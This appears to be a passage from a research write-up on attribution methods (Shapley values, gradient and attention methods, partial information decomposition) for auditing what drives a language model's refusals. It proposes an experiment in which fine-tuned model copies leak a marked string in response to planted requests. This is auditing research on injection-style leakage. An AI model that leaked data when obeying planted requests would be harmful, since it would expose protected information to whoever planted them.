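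Nematov and colleagues also wrote questions with known relationships between the documents. When two documents gave the same answer in different words, the first one got more credit. They call this position bias in the scores. But in their example, the model copied the wording of whichever document came first, and the method scored the probability of that exact wording, so the extra credit may be accurate.

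When the answer required two documents, every method gave more credit to the document containing the final answer than to the one linking it to the question. For example, one document named the most popular actor on a fictional planet and the other gave that actor's salary. Nematov and colleagues conclude that the methods undervalue the linking document. But exact Shapley values would be equal if neither document helped alone, so the unequal scores suggest that the salary document made the response more likely by itself, perhaps because the model could guess that it was about the right actor.

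In both examples, the disagreement is partly about what the scores should explain. An auditor who cares only whether the model leaked or refused should use that outcome as the target rather than the exact wording of the reply.

### An experiment that would compare them directly

A direct comparison needs a model whose use of its inputs is known. Researchers could fine-tune four copies of an open model to follow the four refusal rules in the tables above, then check each copy on every combination of notices. The model must be open because gradient and attention methods use its internal values. A second set of copies could apply the same rules to leaking a marked string, with planted requests in place of notices.

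The researchers would use each method to explain the copies under two conditions. In the first, they would give it only a log in which the notices agree in 99% of conversations, plus reruns of the model on those logged prompts with parts removed. In the second, they would vary the notices independently and use several wordings. Every method should have the same number of model runs, since exact Shapley values and repeated sampling for PID can require far more runs than a gradient.

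To score the methods, the researchers would give an analyst only each method's numbers. The analyst would then try to identify the rule the model follows and predict how often the model refuses when one notice is missing or reworded. This avoids judging PID by a deletion test that was designed for scores of individual parts. For averages over conversations, the test should include BROJA and at least one other PID measure. For single responses, it should include the shared-exclusions measure, which is most naturally compared with Shapley interactions.

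The comparison also needs a baseline, the table of refusal rates for each combination of inputs. An auditor calculates PID from this table and the input frequencies, so the atoms contain no further information about the model. With two notices, anyone can read the rule from four refusal rates. PID could be more useful than the table when there are many prompts and wordings, because the table is then too large to read, while a few atoms might still predict what happens when someone changes the prompt.
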